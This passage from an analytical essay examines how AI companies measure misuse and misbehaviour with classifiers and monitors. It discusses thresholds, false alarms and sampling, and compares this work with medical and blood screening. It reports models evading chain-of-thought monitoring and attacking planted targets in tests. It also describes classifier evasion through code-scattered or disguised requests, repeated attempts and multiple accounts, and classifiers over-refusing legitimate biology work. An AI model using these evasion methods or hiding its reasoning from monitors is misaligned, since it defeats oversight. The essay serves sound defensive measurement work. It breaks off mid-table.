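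The figures for users are even more sensitive to false alarms. Suppose each user sends 50 messages a week and is counted as showing signs of psychosis if any one of them is flagged. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 messages would then wrongly count about 0.05% of users, which is most of the reported 0.07%. OpenAI may well use a better rule, but outsiders can't check.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

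*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's largest published study of this kind, analysed about 1.5 million randomly chosen conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations in which Claude could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude.

The study screened conversations in two stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and passed on 110,233, or 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these for several problems on a scale from none to severe. It rated 0.076% of all conversations, about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief in a government plot against them.

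To check the first stage, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Haiku removed 11.7% of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. Opus also read the conversations that Haiku removed, so this check avoids verification bias if Opus is right. If Haiku removed the same share of severe cases in the main study, the 0.076% would rise to 0.086%. The true correction is probably smaller, since Haiku removed mild cases more often than serious ones. But the conversations in the check weren't typical. Haiku removed 78% of them, compared with 93% in the main study, so its miss rate in the main study could be different too.

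The check on Opus was much smaller. One person labelled 50 conversations for seven problems, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement, but 50 conversations are too few to establish an error rate anywhere near as low as 0.076%. Even if Opus had made no false severe ratings among them, its false-positive rate could have been as high as 6%.

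The flag rate itself sets a better limit on the false alarm rate. False alarms are a subset of the flags, so a classifier that flags 0.076% of conversations as severe can't be wrong about much more than 0.076% of the harmless ones. Its specificity must therefore be at least about 99.92%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar argument for a related measure, the 0.048% of conversations with signs that a user had adopted or acted on a false belief. They reason that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many more detections. That is correct, but at a specificity of 99.95%, every one of those detections could still be wrong.

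The study contains direct evidence of some false alarms. One classifier looked for users who treated Claude as an authority over them. When the researchers sorted the conversations it flagged into types, the second most common was the reverse, in which users made Claude call them "Master" and act as a servant.

The published confidence intervals account for sampling error but not classification errors. The interval for the 0.048% figure is therefore narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, even though the researchers say their results aren't "high-precision estimates". They also describe the 0.048% as probably a lower bound, because users may act on a false belief without telling Claude. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the figure could still be too high if false alarms outnumber them.

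Comparisons within the study are more trustworthy than its absolute rates. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Classification errors would have to differ greatly between the two subjects to explain this gap.

### Whether Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol

Comparing two models can avoid the problem of estimating absolute rates, but only if the classifier is equally sensitive to harmful outputs from both. If it misses half of the cases from each model, for example, the misses don't bias the ratio of the two rates.

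When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model had drawn about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Misbehaviour here means the model doing something its user didn't want, whereas most safety classifiers look for misuse by users. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce a new final turn for every task. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

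| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Tasks with a flag at severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Tasks where the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested | 9.6% | 2.8% |

The gap at severity 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. The reduction is 53%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 69% if the flags are independent.

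Sensitivity is a bigger worry. OpenAI says it judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor because its chains of thought are shorter, are more often empty or nearly empty, and often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the drop in flags and the drop in monitorability as separate points and doesn't discuss whether the second could have contributed to the first.

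The monitor may therefore have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. This is an inference, as OpenAI doesn't report the monitor's sensitivity for either model on these tasks. Assuming no false alarms, the real reduction would be 38% if the monitor was three-quarters as sensitive to Astra as to Sol, and zero if it was 47% as sensitive.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that a company can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the judge is equally accurate on all of them, an assumption the paper calls judge invariance. OpenAI's results give a reason to doubt that assumption in this case.

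Other results suggest that Astra really does behave better. In a test with planted targets that the models weren't supposed to attack, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In simulated office work, without extra instructions on when to ask for approval, 18.8% of Sol's runs had a bad outcome, compared with 3.4% of Astra's. Both tests measure what the models did, so a model can't pass them by writing less about its plans. Astra's actions alone also gave monitors more evidence than Sol's did, though a monitor that saw everything still did worse on Astra at most output lengths.

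False alarms could mean that Astra's improvement is larger than OpenAI reported. If 10 of the flags for each model were wrong, the real counts would be 24 for Astra and 63 for the other model, a reduction of 62%.

A model's awareness of being tested is harder to correct for. OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra after leaving out tasks where either model mentioned being tested. But a model that writes down less of its reasoning may notice a test without mentioning it.

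Astra probably does misbehave less often than Sol, but the figure of one-half is much less certain than the count of flags suggests. OpenAI could test it by having experts read both the reasoning and the actions in a random sample of Astra's unflagged tasks. Astra would have as many serious cases as Sol had flags if 39 had been missed, or about 1 in 1,400 unflagged tasks. At that rate, a sample of about 4,200 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. To compare the two miss rates, experts would also need to read a similar sample of Sol's tasks.

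### The contractor exchanges without biology classifiers

Anthropic has had to look for misses in traffic that no biology classifier had screened. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 workers from outside vendors had access during that time and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so the flag rate for this traffic was zero.

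Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts of the exchanges, and it later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent for harmful biological content. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Anthropic's staff read the remaining 62 and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

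For events this rare, scanning every exchange is far better than labelling a random sample. If 5 of the 133 million exchanges had been real attempts to build a weapon, a random sample of 300,000 would have had about a 1% chance of including even one. Finding none in that sample would not have ruled out as many as about 1,330 attempts across all the exchanges.

The result still depends on the scan's sensitivity. The scanning model checks only what people typed, so it might miss a request that looks harmful only alongside Claude's answer, or one disguised as ordinary vaccine research. If Anthropic knows which red-teaming exchanges asked for dangerous biology, it can measure sensitivity by counting how many of them the scan flagged. That measurement would be based on real attempts to get harmful help, though people paid to test a model may write more openly than an attacker trying not to be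 noticed.

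## Separate operating points for blocking and for measurement

Anthropic's scan of the contractor exchanges could only measure misuse, because the answers had gone out long before. On live traffic, a company also has to decide which answers to block and which accounts to act against, and one threshold can't serve all three purposes well.

### Ten million exchanges and three cut-offs

Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges in a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. A probe scores every exchange and escalates anything above a low cut-off to a larger model. The company blocks the answer if the larger model confirms the flag. It considers action against the account only if the exchange also passes a much stricter cut-off. The rates below are for the two stages combined.

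| Action | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Harmful | Harmless | Total | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 99% | 5% | 990 | 499,950 | 500,940 | 0.2% |
| Block | 90% | 0.05% | 900 | 5,000 | 5,900 | 15% |
| Act against the account | 50% | 0.001% | 500 | 100 | 600 | 83% |

Only 1 in 500 escalated exchanges is harmful, but escalation only sends them to the larger model for review. Blocking interrupts five or six harmless requests for every harmful answer it stops. Most people would accept that for questions about weapons, but few would for swearing. Even at the strictest cut-off, about one in six flagged exchanges is harmless, so a person should read the exchange before the company bans anyone.

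Suppose the company must use one cut-off for everything. If it picks the one for blocking, the senders of 5,000 harmless requests could lose their accounts. If it picks the one for account action, 500 harmful answers reach users instead of 100. Refusing everything that the probe escalates would stop 90 more harmful answers than blocking does, but it would also wrongly refuse about 495,000 more requests, or 5,500 for each extra harmful answer stopped.

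None of the three totals is a good estimate of the 1,000 harmful exchanges either. The closest, 600, includes 100 false alarms and only half of the harmful exchanges.

### Attempts and harmful answers that got through

The company might want to know how many harmful exchanges people attempted (1,000) or how many harmful answers reached them (100). It can estimate both with two-phase sampling. Suppose experts label 20,000 exchanges, which would take one person about a year at five minutes each.

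| Group | Exchanges | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful found, on average | Standard error of the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 5,900 | 900 | 2,000 | 305 | 39 |
| Escalated but not blocked | 495,040 | 90 | 8,000 | 1.5 | 74 |
| Never escalated | 9,499,060 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 97 |

The standard error for all attempts is about 128, or 13% of the true number. For harmful answers that got through, it is about 122, which is larger than the number the company is trying to estimate. The blocked group contains 90% of the harmful exchanges but contributes less than a tenth of the variance, so reading more blocked exchanges would barely reduce the standard error.

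As before, harmful exchanges are hardest to count in the group with the lowest scores. Experts who read 10,000 exchanges from that group would almost always find nothing harmful, but that result would be consistent with as many as 2,850 harmful exchanges in the whole group.

The middle group is easier to improve. Suppose 60 of its 90 harmful exchanges are among the 5,000 that came closest to being blocked. Experts who read those 5,000 would find all 60, whereas a random 5,000 from the group would contain about one harmful exchange. The company can identify those 5,000 only if it has kept the larger model's scores.

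### What each use needs

The threshold for blocking needs to reflect how much harm each kind of error does, which can change from week to week. Someone may publish a new jailbreak, or the company may replace its fallback model, as Anthropic did when it switched Fable 5's fallback to the newer Opus 5. With a better fallback, a false alarm harms the user less, which justifies a lower threshold as long as the new model can't give the harmful help itself.

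Even within one blocking system, different thresholds can follow different rules. In their first two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming and the second to flag 0.1% of the WildChat conversations. Neither rule requires knowing how many real users ask for harmful help. That makes the rules practical for blocking, but a system can meet both targets while its owner has no idea how common misuse is.

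Measurement has stricter requirements. It needs a random sample from below every threshold, including the lowest, because that is where the missed harmful exchanges are. It also needs the labellers' error rates. If the experts in the example wrongly label 1 in 10,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, they will make about one such mistake among the exchanges they label from the group that the probe never escalated. Each exchange labelled harmful in that group counts as 950, so a single mistake would nearly double the estimate.

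The company also needs to store its scores, so that it can check other thresholds later, as the Dutch bowel screening programme did.

The definition of harm also has to stay the same. If the company must change it, experts can label one month's sample under both the old and new definitions. If they count 1,000 harmful exchanges under the old definition and 800 under the new one, a fall from 1,000 to 800 in the reported count after the change isn't evidence that users are behaving better.

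The company can then change the blocking threshold without affecting the estimate. Suppose it lowers the threshold to catch 95% of harmful exchanges, and the false-positive rate rises to 0.2%. Monthly blocks rise from 5,900 to about 20,900, even if users behave as before. The estimate from the labelled sample is still about 1,000 attempts on average, because an expert's label doesn't depend on the threshold. The number of harmful answers that get through falls from 100 to 50, but 20,000 labels are far too few to detect that change reliably.

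### How blocking distorts measurement

Keeping the two uses apart is harder than choosing two numbers, because blocking changes the traffic that the company wants to measure.

The most direct problem is that a blocked answer may not exist. If a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, experts can judge the request but not the help the user would have received. Stopping the model partway through has a similar effect. When LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis, the majority of refusals on most of its benchmarks came after the model had begun to work. The model had typically run four commands by then, and nobody can tell from the log whether the finished analysis would have been dangerous, useful or wrong. Only the model's developer could rerun the request on a private copy without the classifier.

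Users also react to being blocked, which distorts the measurements. Suppose each of the 900 blocked harmful requests in the example comes from a different person, who rewords it and tries twice more. The number of harmful requests rises from 1,000 to 2,800, although the number of people making them is the same. Counting people, or counting a run of retries as one attempt, would reduce this error. Harmless users may leave instead. If virologists stop using a model that keeps refusing them, false alarms in biology will fall and the classifier's PPV will rise, even though the classifier hasn't improved. AI companies don't appear to publish how often blocked users retry or leave.

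Attackers may disguise their requests instead. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scatter a harmful question across pieces of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. Others tell the model to replace chemical names with harmless words such as food flavourings. These tricks can make the answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. A simple count of harmful exchanges before and after the classifier may therefore give equal weight to exchanges that differ in how much they help an attacker.

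### Benchmarking Fable 5 when another model answers

Published independent tests of Fable 5 show these distortions. Evaluators wanted to measure what it could do, but the model's classifiers kept stopping it or passing the work to Opus 4.8.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its launch and recorded a fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. It included the fallback answers in Fable 5's score of 64.9. Anthropic put the rate in ordinary use at under 5% of sessions, so how often fallbacks happen depends on what people ask.

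Whether evaluators noticed a switch depended on how they ran the model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched models automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with work by Opus 4.8. Evaluators who used Anthropic's developer interface got a refusal instead, unless they turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

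Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) says the firm turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8 because Fable 5 often refused biology and cybersecurity questions. With the fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond and ranked 2nd. When the firm counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.6% and ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 correctly answered the questions that make up the 37.6-point difference. It must therefore have received between 38% and 44% of all the questions, because Fable 5 itself got 56% right.

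Across the firm's whole index, the same change in counting lowered the score by only about 0.2 points. An average over all subjects can hide the fact that a classifier blocks a large part of one subject.

The effect was even larger in one test of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench, a test of software operations. The first two scores in this table come from Vals AI, and the third is calculated from its figures.

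| How to count | Tasks | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback answers count as Fable 5.1's own | 262 | 60 | 22.9% |
| Any task with a fallback counts as a failure | 262 | 28 | 10.7% |
| Leave out tasks with a fallback | 67 | 28 | 41.8% |

The 22.9% is the relevant figure for a customer who has the fallback on, and the 10.7% for one who can't use a fallback. The 41.8% may misstate the model's real ability because it covers only the 67 tasks the classifier left in, which may be easier or harder than the rest. This problem is much like verification bias in medicine.

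Leaving out even a few refusals can change a ranking. Tessl, a software company, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks and reported average scores of 92.9 and 92.0. It excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If Fable 5 gets zero for those tasks, its average drops to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 ranks higher unless it scored very badly on them.

Retuning the classifiers then made new scores no longer comparable with earlier ones. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores in June with those after its re-release, when Anthropic had added the stricter cybersecurity classifier. On APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, the score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks that involve finding faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Scores on tasks that involve connecting systems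 fell by only two points, and scores on a separate test of professional work hardly changed.

Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier. The pattern supports this, since Anthropic had warned that the classifier would flag more debugging requests. Someone who saw only the overall scores might have concluded that the model had become worse at programming.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that Anthropic's safeguards make it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, and that a score without them would describe a version the public can't use. That is true for outsiders, but Anthropic has the same model without some of the safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, lists scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos on ProgramBench, a coding test. Fable 5's classifiers block the tasks in that test, so running it with the fallback on would in effect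 measure Opus 4.8, which scores 79% to 88%. Regulators who want to know what an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak need the score without the classifiers, and customers need the score with them.

### Shadow deployment as a partial remedy

A shadow deployment, like the one Anthropic ran for its probe-based system, avoids some of these distortions because users have no reason to react to verdicts they never see. A company that plans to replace a classifier can run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a month, so that any difference in flag rates comes from the classifiers, not the users. If it only wants to move the threshold, it can apply the new threshold to stored scores instead.

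If the company only recorded verdicts for a month, it would let through 900 harmful answers in the example that it would otherwise have blocked. That is unacceptable for biological weapons, so an existing classifier has to keep blocking while the new one runs in shadow. The traffic then still reflects how people respond to the existing classifier. For a mild category such as insults, the company could let through a random 1% of flagged exchanges, about 59 in the example, and see what happens next.

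Shadow deployment also can't show how attackers will adapt, because they don't yet have anything to adapt to. Companies still need red-teaming for that.

### Meta's test of looser enforcement

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has raised its thresholds for removing posts while separately measuring how much harmful content people see. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, from Tech Policy Press, quotes chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's statement on January 7, 2025, that the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content". The filters would focus on illegal and very serious violations, and Meta would usually wait for a user to report less serious ones.

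Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The company then turned off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others and, in some cases, required several reviews before a removal. By the end of March, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

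The number of mistakes is a poor measure of accuracy, though. A platform that removes 1,000 posts and gets 150 wrong can halve its mistakes by removing 500 and getting 75 wrong, without becoming more accurate. The digital rights group SMEX argues that Meta makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations.

Precision, another name for PPV, is more informative. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, and more than 90% of removals were correct on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The latest figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), are about 91% and 92% at the end of June 2026. If 15% of American removals were wrong before the change and 9% afterwards, a 75% fall in mistakes would require Meta to remove nearly 60% fewer posts. This is only a rough check, because Meta doesn't give precision for the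 United States alone, but it suggests that SMEX is largely right.

Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Since people posted hundreds of billions of items, that could still mean hundreds of millions of wrong removals in three months.

Meta labels samples of content to estimate the prevalence of harmful content and see whether more got through. Prevalence stayed roughly level in most categories. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

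| Period | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Higher again | The changes to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
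| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The early part of this record is good evidence for measuring harm separately from blocking it. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on less content in a range of policy areas, while its samples showed that people were seeing more violent content. Meta said its own changes were partly responsible, and it then took steps to limit the increase, including better guidance for enforcement. A company that judged harm by counting removals would have concluded that harm had fallen.

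The later part shows what happens when the definition changes. Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but the largest rise came in mid-2025, when Meta retrained its reviewers and changed their workflow. The higher thresholds might explain a few hundredths of a percentage point or much more, and nobody outside Meta can tell which. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had already attributed an earlier rise in the same category to better training for its labellers. Labelling one earlier sample under both the old and new instructions would have shown how much of each rise was real.

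The series may have another break in 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, said that the company would start using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. A change in the measured rate between late 2025 and mid-2026 could therefore come partly from the new method, although Meta attributes the rise in violent content to events. The March report also mentions a bug that very briefly more than doubled false positives, which shows that operating points can move unintentionally.

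Better classifiers may have helped Meta more than any choice of threshold. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and precision didn't fall over roughly the same period. Meta attributes the drop in prevalence to using large language models to close gaps in enforcement. In early tests described in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, an AI system found more than twice as many sexual solicitations as human reviewers did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%.

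Meta's task is also easier than that of an AI company looking for rare misuse. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample of 10,000 views contains about 20 violations, compared with about one in a sample of the same size from the ten-million-exchange example. And a post exists before Meta removes it, so reviewers can label exactly what users would have seen.

### The case for a single threshold

Some companies may still reasonably prefer one threshold. A single threshold is easier to test and to explain to a user or a court, and each extra one is another setting that someone can get wrong.

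The contractor incident at Anthropic supports this argument less than it seems to. One setting had turned off both blocking and logging, so the company also lost the record that should have revealed that blocking had stopped. Separate controls would have been more complicated, but with logging still on, a sudden run of harmful scores might have alerted someone months earlier.

The accountability argument against separate thresholds is harder to answer. The company in the example could advertise that it detects 99% of harmful exchanges and that 83% of its flags are correct. Both statements would be true, but they come from different thresholds, and no threshold in the example achieves both. Mixing figures this way is impossible with a single threshold. Companies that use several should publish the sensitivity, false-positive rate and action for each one, and most AI companies currently publish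 much less.

Holding a company to one threshold also requires agreement on which one. EFF, an American digital rights group, says companies should let automated systems remove content or suspend accounts only when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in their accuracy. That rule is sensible for bans, but if it set the only threshold in the example, the company would probably have to use the strictest of the three, and half of the harmful answers would reach users. The rule is less convincing for a short pause or a fallback, because EFF is writing about posts and accounts, where a wrong removal silences someone.

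Privacy is the strongest reason for doing less measurement. Of the 20,000 exchanges that experts read in the example, about 19,700 are harmless, and the company never blocked 18,000 of them. Many could be private conversations about health, work or family. A company that blocks at one threshold and doesn't measure anything could delete harmless exchanges as soon as it has answered them.

Anthropic, by contrast, announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says the data will help it detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false positives, and that it won't use the data to train new models. It also logs every time a person looks at the data.

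The policy has already prevented some independent measurement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the private questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new privacy safeguards for business users in September, alongside Fable 5.1.

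Keeping everything for 30 days also doesn't work well for measuring trends. It stores far more conversations than a sample needs, but deletes them too soon for experts to label last year's traffic under this year's rules. To measure trends, a company could keep the scores of all exchanges without the text, and keep the text of only the labelled sample (0.2% of conversations in the example) for longer, with names removed and tight limits on who can read it. Removing names doesn't make a conversation about someone's illness or marriage anonymous, so users should be able to find out that the company keeps this sample and, at least for the milder categories of harm, to opt out.

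## Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The formulas for base rates and thresholds apply to any imperfect test, but cancer screening has some features that safety classifiers lack. Tumours don't react to the test, the person tested is the one who may benefit, and trials have measured the benefit. A woman can also decline breast screening, whereas a company can't let users opt out of a classifier that guards against biological weapons, because attackers would opt out.

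### Users can try again

Some users change their behaviour when a developer lowers a classifier's threshold, whereas tumours don't respond to a screening programme's cut-off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes sophisticated attackers who continuously test the safeguards. Attackers can also keep trying even if they learn nothing from each failure.

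If a classifier misses a share m of harmful requests and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is:

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

| Missed per attempt | Chance of a miss in 10 attempts | Chance of a miss in 100 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 69 |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | 23 |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 14 |

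An attacker needs to get past a classifier only once, so repeated attempts favour the attacker. If its misses are unrelated, a classifier with a sensitivity of 99% has a 63% chance of letting something through to a person who tries 100 times. In medicine, repetition helps the screening programme, because a later round can find a slow-growing tumour that an earlier one missed. A test that misses a quarter of cancers in each round misses only one in sixteen over two rounds, again if its misses are unrelated.

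The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. Sending the same request 100 times works no better than sending it once if the classifier always gives it the same score. If the 1% comes from one attacker in 100 who has a method that always works, while the other 99 never succeed, the chance of success stays at 1% however many times each attacker tries. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 63%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing that plots the 1%, 3% and 5% curves, warns that near-duplicate, random and adaptive attempts each produce a different curve.

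Repeating a request matters in practice. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model received 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no special wording to get round its refusals. For about 42% of the requests, at least one of the 100 answers was harmful. That figure rests on the author's informal reading of the answers, and the test covered the model's refusals rather than a separate classifier.

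*LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a competition in which teams tried to get hidden instructions past several detectors. Successful teams failed an average of 89 times before beating the weakest detector and 506 times before beating the strongest. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those averages would imply miss rates of about 1.1% and 0.2%. But the number of attempts varied far more between teams than equal chances would produce, so some teams were probably much better attackers than others. The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded.

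Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a lower score to jailbreaks that need skilled prompting and many retries. Unlike the need for skill, the need for retries is a weak obstacle on its own, because software can make 500 attempts in an afternoon.

Breast screening researchers report the chance of a false alarm over ten years of mammograms as well as at each appointment. AI companies could likewise publish the chance of a miss over 1, 10 and 100 attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the test, so that nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards.

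### Counting flags by account

The attacker who makes 100 attempts at a miss rate of 1% also sets off the classifier about 99 times. If the company suspends the account at the third flag, the attacker succeeds only if one of the first three attempts gets through. The chance of that is about 3%, even though the classifier is no better than before.

OpenAI introduced a version of this in November 2026 for users who ask ChatGPT for material that sexualises children. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), ChatGPT shows a warning, directs the user to specialised support and suspends the account for 24 hours. Repeat offenders may lose the account permanently. If the classifier missed 1% of attempts, a single account making one attempt a day would take 69 days to reach an even chance of getting one through.

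The attacker can open more accounts. Using ten accounts instead of one, with three attempts on each, raises the chance of success from 3% to 26%. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore suggests making disposable accounts harder to get, for example by checking identity or payment details. These checks also burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

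Another defence is to look for related requests from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests as they arrive and calls on a language model only when a single request or a whole group looks suspicious. In simulated traffic, it detected attacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, with almost no added delay for 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. It could be much smaller at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, because the simulations had only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

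Repeated attempts also strengthen the case for Anthropic's safety margin. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of attempts, but only 1 in 20 of those misses gets past the margin to dangerous material. Over 100 attempts, the attacker's chance of reaching dangerous material is then about 5%, compared with 63% if every miss reached it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card makes the related point that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. If an attacker needs help with five steps and has a 63% chance of getting it for each, the chance of getting help with all five is about 10%. That figure assumes the steps are independent, but a method that works for one step may well work for the next.

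### An earlier warning from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers have studied base rates in settings with an adversary. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, began with the base-rate problem in a medical test, then considered the same problem in software that watches a computer network for break-ins.

Axelsson then imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day. With two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, the base rate is 1 record in 50,000. For two-thirds of alarms to be genuine, the software would have to detect every intrusion and have a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such systems more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

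The next table uses his base rate and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The last column, which is not in his analysis, treats the detection rate as the chance of catching a whole intrusion.

| Detection rate | Share of alarms that are genuine | Chance that at least one of five intrusions goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 99% | 66% | 5% |
| 70% | 58% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |

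Axelsson was right that the detection rate hardly affects the share of alarms that are genuine, but it greatly affects whether an intruder who tries five times gets through. His conclusion suits an alarm that calls a person to investigate. It would be a poor guide to blocking answers about biological weapons, where a single miss may be enough to cause serious harm.

Axelsson also saw that people stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. He expected that nobody would check them if there were 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. An adversary can take advantage of this by choosing when to attack, whereas the timing of a tumour doesn't depend on how alert the radiologist is. Axelsson cites a US Marine Corps manual from the 1940s that advises getting round alarm systems in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms.

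So false alarms can lower the sensitivity of the whole system, including the people in it. This strengthens the case for a second stage between the first classifier and the human reviewers. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals, because acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring them makes the system useless. A company can reasonably wait before banning a user, but it has to decide whether to block an answer while the user is still there.

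### Who benefits from the test

The UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme* rule out any programme that has no prospect of benefiting the person screened. Many safety classifiers would fail that test. A virology student whose question triggers a classifier gains nothing from it beyond the protection that everyone else gets. Classifiers that look for signs of suicidal planning are one exception. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* also presents its new warnings partly as a way to point users towards help.

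This difference affects consent. The committee says people should get enough information about the benefits and risks of screening to make an informed choice, including the choice to refuse. An AI company can tell users that classifiers check their conversations, but users who object have no real choice except to use another product.

False alarms also have to be weighed differently. A woman called back after a mammogram has a bad few weeks, but she accepted that risk for a chance of finding her own cancer early. When a classifier wrongly blocks a user, that user bears the loss, while most of the classifier's benefit goes to strangers. The cost rule adds the loss and the benefit together regardless of who receives each.

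Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 requests in a month. They might come from 1,000 people interrupted once each, or from 20 virologists interrupted 50 times each. The cost rule treats these as equal if every interruption has the same cost C. But the virologists may have to stop using the model altogether, and they get no more protection in return than anyone else. A company should therefore check how its false alarms are distributed among users as well as how many there are.

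None of this shows that thresholds should be higher. The possible victims of an attack haven't agreed to any risk either, and they have more to lose than someone who wants an answer.

### What blood centres tell donors

Screening blood donors is a closer match to AI safety classifiers than cancer screening is, because blood centres test donors mainly to protect the patients who will receive the blood. The American rules are in *Testing Requirements for Relevant Transfusion-Transmitted Infections* (eCFR) and the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). A "reactive" result suggests an infection.

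| Decision | What the rules require |
|---|---|
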